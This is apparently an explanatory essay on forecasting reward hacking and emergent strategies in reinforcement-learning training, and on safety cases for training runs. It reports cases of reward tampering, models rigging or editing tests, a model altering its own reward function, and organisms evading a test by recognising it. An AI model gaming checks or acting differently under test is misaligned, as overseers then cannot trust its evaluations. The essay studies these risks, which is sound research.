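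The same game shows the role of exploration. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions considered. Changing those rewards can't retarget it, so the theorem doesn't apply. An algorithm that can reach several more rooms might stay in the first because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two values would then make it leave to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable for this reason. Quantities such as the effective horizon address the separate question of whether a particular run explores well enough.

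In 2022 they considered such training safe for the time being, because agents could not learn the long action sequences needed to seek power in the real world. Since the events of July 2026, that assumption is much harder to rely on. Their paper also lists cases where the theorem gives no cause for concern, including systems whose aims match human interests and systems that can be retargeted only between immediate actions.

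Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to power-seeking theorems and examines what they imply about existential risk from AI. For forecasting, the theorems give at most a reason to check for strategies that preserve access, time or choice. They do not give the probability that a given training run will find such a strategy.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

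Turner, who also led both power-seeking papers, wrote the best-known argument against inferring a trained system's aims from its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward changes a policy by strengthening the computations that led to the reward, and that this process need not produce a policy that aims to get reward.

In his example, a robot learns to put rubbish in a bin, and a person presses a button to give it reward each time it succeeds. The resulting updates strengthen steps such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a drive to do so, and pressing it might weaken the drives it already has. The robot would become a reward-seeker more easily if thoughts about reward had guided its earlier successes.

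Proofs that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward don't refute this, because they assume much more thorough exploration than real systems do. Turner argues that the fact that training selects for reward doesn't refute it either. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching goals and approaching red things. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other aims.

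Mallen and Shlegeris would count Turner's robot as a kludge, so the two accounts agree that different aims can earn equal reward. They differ in how readily they would expect reward-seeking to win out over other aims. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, replied in the comments on the essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should select for it. Lukas Finnveden added that maximising reward and completing the task almost always differ slightly. A system trained on human ratings can usually earn a little more reward by working out what the rater will like.

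The smaller that difference is, the longer reward-seeking takes to overtake an honest drive. In the replicator model, from the same starting shares, it takes 50 times as long with an advantage of 0.01 per rollout as with an advantage of 0.5. Steve Byrnes raised the possibility that a system that already cares about the task, and understands its situation, might avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward instead. The most rewarding behaviour could then stay undiscovered however long the run.

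Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. Critics object that the claim is still too broad, because these methods can produce a network that plans ahead internally, and that planning could be aimed at reward.

After reward hacking became common in language models, many people took it as evidence against the claim that reward is not the optimization target. The reply *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* distinguishes two behaviours. A model that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to satisfy the specification. A reward optimiser would target the reward signal itself, for instance by editing the reward function to return the largest possible number. The reply counts nearly all observed hacks as the first kind. The distinction isn't always clear. In one commenter's example, a model told to minimise a program's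 running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, and ordinary specification gaming if the timer is only an input to it.

He also withdrew an argument that assumed a system would learn about reward too late for reward-seeking thoughts to become central. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen such thoughts from the start. Another commenter on the follow-up suggested a middle position. In this view, the goal of OpenAI's o3 seemed to be to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, and the model would tamper with test code but probably would not have short-circuited its own reward.

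Turner argues that even if a behaviour would earn the most reward, training won't necessarily produce a system that pursues it. The argument doesn't predict a specific strategy either, but it gives forecasters a reason to examine what the policy is already doing when it earns reward. The policy is more likely to learn to exploit a small flaw in the scorer that it often comes close to than a large one that no rollout approaches.

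As direct evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a Claude model towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which he takes as support for his view. But at that rate, about 1 in 4,100, a run with 256 rollouts per step would contain one such attempt about every 16 steps, often enough for training to reinforce it if it increased the reward.

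## Can such forecasts work in principle, and how would they be tested?

Two objections limit how specific a forecast of a capable system's strategies can be, however good the methods become, but neither rules out forecasting altogether. One is that the forecaster would have to be as capable as the system. The other is that the outcome depends on accidents early in the run.

### Foreseeing the win but not the route

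The first argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk. It is named after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the argument with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that it would steer the game towards a win.

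You can be sure who will win a game without being sure which moves they will make. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are the same for both players, but you would bet on Deep Blue to win and on RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

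A forecaster can make a similar mistake with long strategies. In the earlier example of 20 choices with two options each, a forecaster who can't tell which options are right might give each a probability of 0.5, and so give the whole strategy a probability of about one in a million. That would be correct for RandomBlue. But a policy that can tell which options are right will complete the strategy almost every time, even though 0.5 fairly described the forecaster's ignorance. The forecaster should instead multiply the policy's own probabilities at each choice, which can be estimated by sampling the policy.

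Forecasters rarely need to predict exact moves. Someone can predict that a policy will supply its own `run_tests()` without predicting a line of the code or being a better programmer than the policy. But a forecast can be too broad to be useful. Vingean uncertainty allows the forecast "It will find some way to pass the checker", but that doesn't help a developer repair the checker. To close a loophole, the developer has to find it, which may take as much skill as the policy needs. The forecaster does have some advantages, such as access to the scoring code and the use of other models to search it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to predictions made without the help of a machine.

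The forecaster can also sample the policy before training. Every new strategy first appears in a rollout from a policy that someone could have sampled one step earlier, but samples go out of date as training continues.

A predictor doesn't have to understand what it predicts. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could predict Deep Blue's moves accurately by running a second copy of it. SimHack can't solve programming puzzles, but on held-out runs it predicted the onset of exploits in a larger model well, provided that people had already listed those exploits.

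AI Impacts, a research group, notes that a tiny error in measuring a chaotic system's starting state eventually ruins any prediction of its exact course, but that the statistics of its motion may still be predictable. Similarly, a forecaster may be able to say that six runs in ten will end in hacking without being able to say which six.

Most of the exploits found so far did not require superior intelligence. One was a lone "{" that a judge accepted as a correct answer. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system less capable than people can still be unpredictable if it searches a part of the space that people have difficulty handling. Exploits like the "{" are hard to forecast mainly because nobody has looked in the right place, and more searching can help. Vinge's argument will matter more when exploits require skills that the forecasters lack.

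### One population in twelve

The argument from contingency has a famous example in biology. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and began growing them under identical conditions. They live in a liquid that contains a small amount of glucose, which they eat, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use citrate, although each had gone through billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, some bacteria in one population could use it.

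*Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) compared two explanations for how one population evolved the ability to use citrate. The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier changes in this population. Lenski's group had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so the researchers could restart evolution from different points and see how often citrate use evolved again.

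Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, which puts the ancestor's rate of evolving the ability at no more than about 1 in 2.8 trillion, with 95% confidence. They also found none among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability significantly more often. They concluded that some enabling change had occurred by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see its effect.

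A forecaster in 1988 could have correctly named citrate as an unused source of food, but nobody could have said which population would use it or when. Even afterwards, one success in 12 populations is compatible with a chance between 0.2% and 38% per population.

Reinforcement learning has enabling changes too. OpenAI's models learned persistence and collaboration in legitimate tasks before they used them in the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers also save checkpoints, which they can use as Lenski used his frozen samples. They could restart a run from steps 0, 100, 200 and 300, with ten new seeds each time. If the exploit spread in none of the runs from steps 0 and 100, six of those from step 200 and nine of those from step 300, something between steps 100 and 200 had probably made it much more likely, and the developers could look for what changed. Ten seeds per checkpoint would give only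 a rough estimate, since none in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

Training differs from evolution in Lenski's flasks in several ways that make it more predictable. A mutation changes one cell at random and spreads only through that cell's descendants, whereas a GRPO update combines evidence from many rollouts and changes the whole policy, so a success on one prompt can immediately make the same behaviour more likely on others. A language model's pretraining data also includes descriptions of programming tricks and cheating. Its initial chance of rigging a test can therefore be about 1 in 1,000, billions of times higher than the limit for the ancestral bacteria.

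How much chance matters also depends on the environment. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food. They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, and the first of the necessary mutations took as few as 12 generations. A trait that looked like a historical accident in Lenski's experiment became almost routine under stronger selection. Similarly, in the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, hacking took over less reliably when the problems were easier. The random seed is therefore likely to matter most when an exploit is rare and its advantage is small.

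### What people had and had not foreseen

Past experiments give some idea of how specific a successful forecast can be. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and after another 10 million, the hiders were locking the ramps away.

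The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, which they rode to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

The researchers had not predicted box-riding. They could have predicted that agents would exploit some error in the simulated physics, because agents were already well known to do this. Someone who read the movement rules with that in mind might have found box-riding too. Extrapolating from the recent trend would have been misleading, since no major new strategy had appeared for about 270 million episodes.

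Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected many earlier cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and selected them for speed. Some grew tall and stiff and gained speed by falling over instead of walking. Nobody seems to have predicted this. Today any forecaster would predict the general class of result, that selecting for measured speed can produce speed without walking. But that prediction shows little skill, because it is little more than the definition of a reward hack.

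In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's distinctive inputs and not replicate there, while replicating quickly elsewhere. When Ofria changed the inputs to match the main environment, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so that some of them passed the test by luck. Ofria did not predict this second way of evading the test, even though he had already seen the first.

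Knowing the class has not been enough in recent work either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. A persistent model would predictably have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, but this one failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations.

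We can't use these cases to estimate how often forecasts fail. Lehman and colleagues selected stories for being surprising, and nobody collects the runs that went as expected. Hardly anyone wrote down a forecast beforehand, so we also have to rely on what people later remembered expecting.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a developer claims that a training run has less than a 1% chance of producing some dangerous strategy. If the true chance were 1%, n independent runs would all avoid the strategy with probability 0.99^n. This probability falls below 5% at n = 299, so the developer would need 299 runs without a single case to support the claim with 95% confidence. If the strategy appeared once, the developer would need 473 runs.

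| Runs, none with the strategy | Upper limit on the chance per run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues show that tests on this scale are possible with small models, although those runs covered many different training recipes. No developer could repeat a frontier run 300 times. Frontier runs also differ in the starting model, the tasks and the scorer, so ten past runs in which a strategy did not appear are weaker evidence about the next run than ten repetitions of the same run would be.

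Sampling the starting policy doesn't avoid the problem, since a 1% limit would take about 300 times as many rollouts as the run itself.

A more practical approach is to test the forecasting method. If forecasters give probabilities for 50 exploits in each of ten runs, they produce 500 predictions to compare with the outcomes. These provide less evidence than 500 independent predictions would, because outcomes within a run tend to be correlated. Forecasters can also build a long record on small runs, which would show whether their probabilities are reliable at that scale. But applying the method to a frontier run assumes that it doesn't get worse with scale, and phase transitions are a reason to doubt this.

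### Forecasts written down in advance

A forecast is easier to judge if the forecaster commits to it before seeing the results. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI did this for a related problem, predicting how often a finished model will misbehave in use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model rewrite the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their estimates for 20 categories of misbehaviour before they could see any usage data. They also analysed three older models whose results were already known.

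In categories where the rate changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The task was easier than forecasting a training run, because the model already existed and the researchers could sample it. Predicting the direction correctly also doesn't show that the predicted rates were accurate.

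For a training run, the forecaster would have to specify the recipe, the list of exploits, a detector for each, and the share of rollouts and the training step that count as success. The list should include "an exploit not on this list", with its own probability, and someone other than the forecaster should decide whether it occurred. Otherwise a forecaster could score well by listing only familiar exploits.

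Acting on a forecast can make it look wrong. If a developer repairs a loophole because of a forecast that the model will learn to rig its tests, the model doesn't rig them and the forecast appears to have failed. The forecaster can avoid this by predicting what would happen under the original training recipe, and the developer can check that prediction with a smaller, isolated run that keeps the loophole.

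The scoring method should also reward honesty. A *proper scoring rule* is one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score is an example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster who really believes p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

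which is lowest when q = p. The logarithmic score, ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, is also proper, and higher values are better.

The two can give very different impressions of forecasts for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 exploits a 1% chance of spreading, another gives each a 10% chance, and eight spread.

| Forecast for each exploit | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Total logarithmic score (higher is better) |
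|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.079 | −37.8 |
| 10% | 0.074 | −28.1 |

The Brier scores are almost equal, although the first forecaster expected one exploit to spread and the second expected ten. If the exploits are independent, the gap of 9.7 in the logarithmic score means the outcome was more than 15,000 times as likely under the second forecast. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. This discourages forecasters from ruling out an exploit because it never appeared in their samples.

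The asymmetric loss that Deng and colleagues used to score forecasts of early onset is also proper. Every test needs a simpler forecast for comparison, because a sophisticated method adds little if counting hacks in the starting policy works just as well.

### What a training safety case would have to show

Developers have recently begun to write down why they think a training run is safe, and forecasts could become a formal part of these arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In 2024, Anthropic proposed that a safety case for AI should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training a system as well as from deploying it.

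Assessing risks during training has become more urgent. AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

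Several of the requirements would draw on the forecasting methods. thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* includes reviews of training tasks and scorers, analysis of earlier runs, worst-case stress tests and backtesting, which means checking a method against past cases. Reviewing the scorers is a way of listing exploits, and earlier runs could supply the data for a simulator. The developer would also have to describe the remaining risks. thezvi worries about relying on enumeration here, which raises the earlier problem that a list of exploits can miss some.

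According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety rules for AI training"), a news report by 卜, another staff member must also write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently assessing the risk. The training team must answer it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If the safety case and the dissent report both gave probabilities for the same named events, the developer could score them when the run ended and would gradually learn whose assessments to trust.

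The other requirement is that, after a serious incident, researchers investigate the cause with experiments that remove parts of the training process or resample it. Like the citrate replays, these experiments could show when the behaviour first became likely. That would help researchers forecast later runs as well as explain the one that went wrong.

OpenAI has used small training runs as evidence about a large one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it assessed the model's behaviour in smaller ones. Small runs give much weaker evidence about strategies that appear only after long training.

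*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to continue. He mainly discusses safety cases for deployment, but a safety case for training faces the same problem and is harder to make, because the policy will change after reviewers approve it.

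Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between a system and its environment, then argue that the system is safe under specified conditions. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that applying this method to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, which are part of why forecasting is difficult. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, 1,200 agents worked together on the internet, and a safety case that assumed isolated agents in a closed environment would have had little bearing on what they did.

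OpenAI has since started using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company also favours training frontier models without live internet access, and relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain at that stage. Isolation can limit the harm from a strategy that nobody forecast, so a safety case that includes it can still hold when the forecast is less accurate.

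thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will test the claim that training "did not incentivize subversion", with access to checkpoints and selected training data. That test concerns what past training rewarded, so even a favourable result would not show which strategies the next run might find. But with the same access, an assessor could record forecasts at one checkpoint and score them at the next.

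By December 1, OpenAI had gone further and proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each predefined capability threshold. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also an average over large amounts of text, so a new exploit could become common during a reinforcement learning run without bringing the model any closer to the next threshold.
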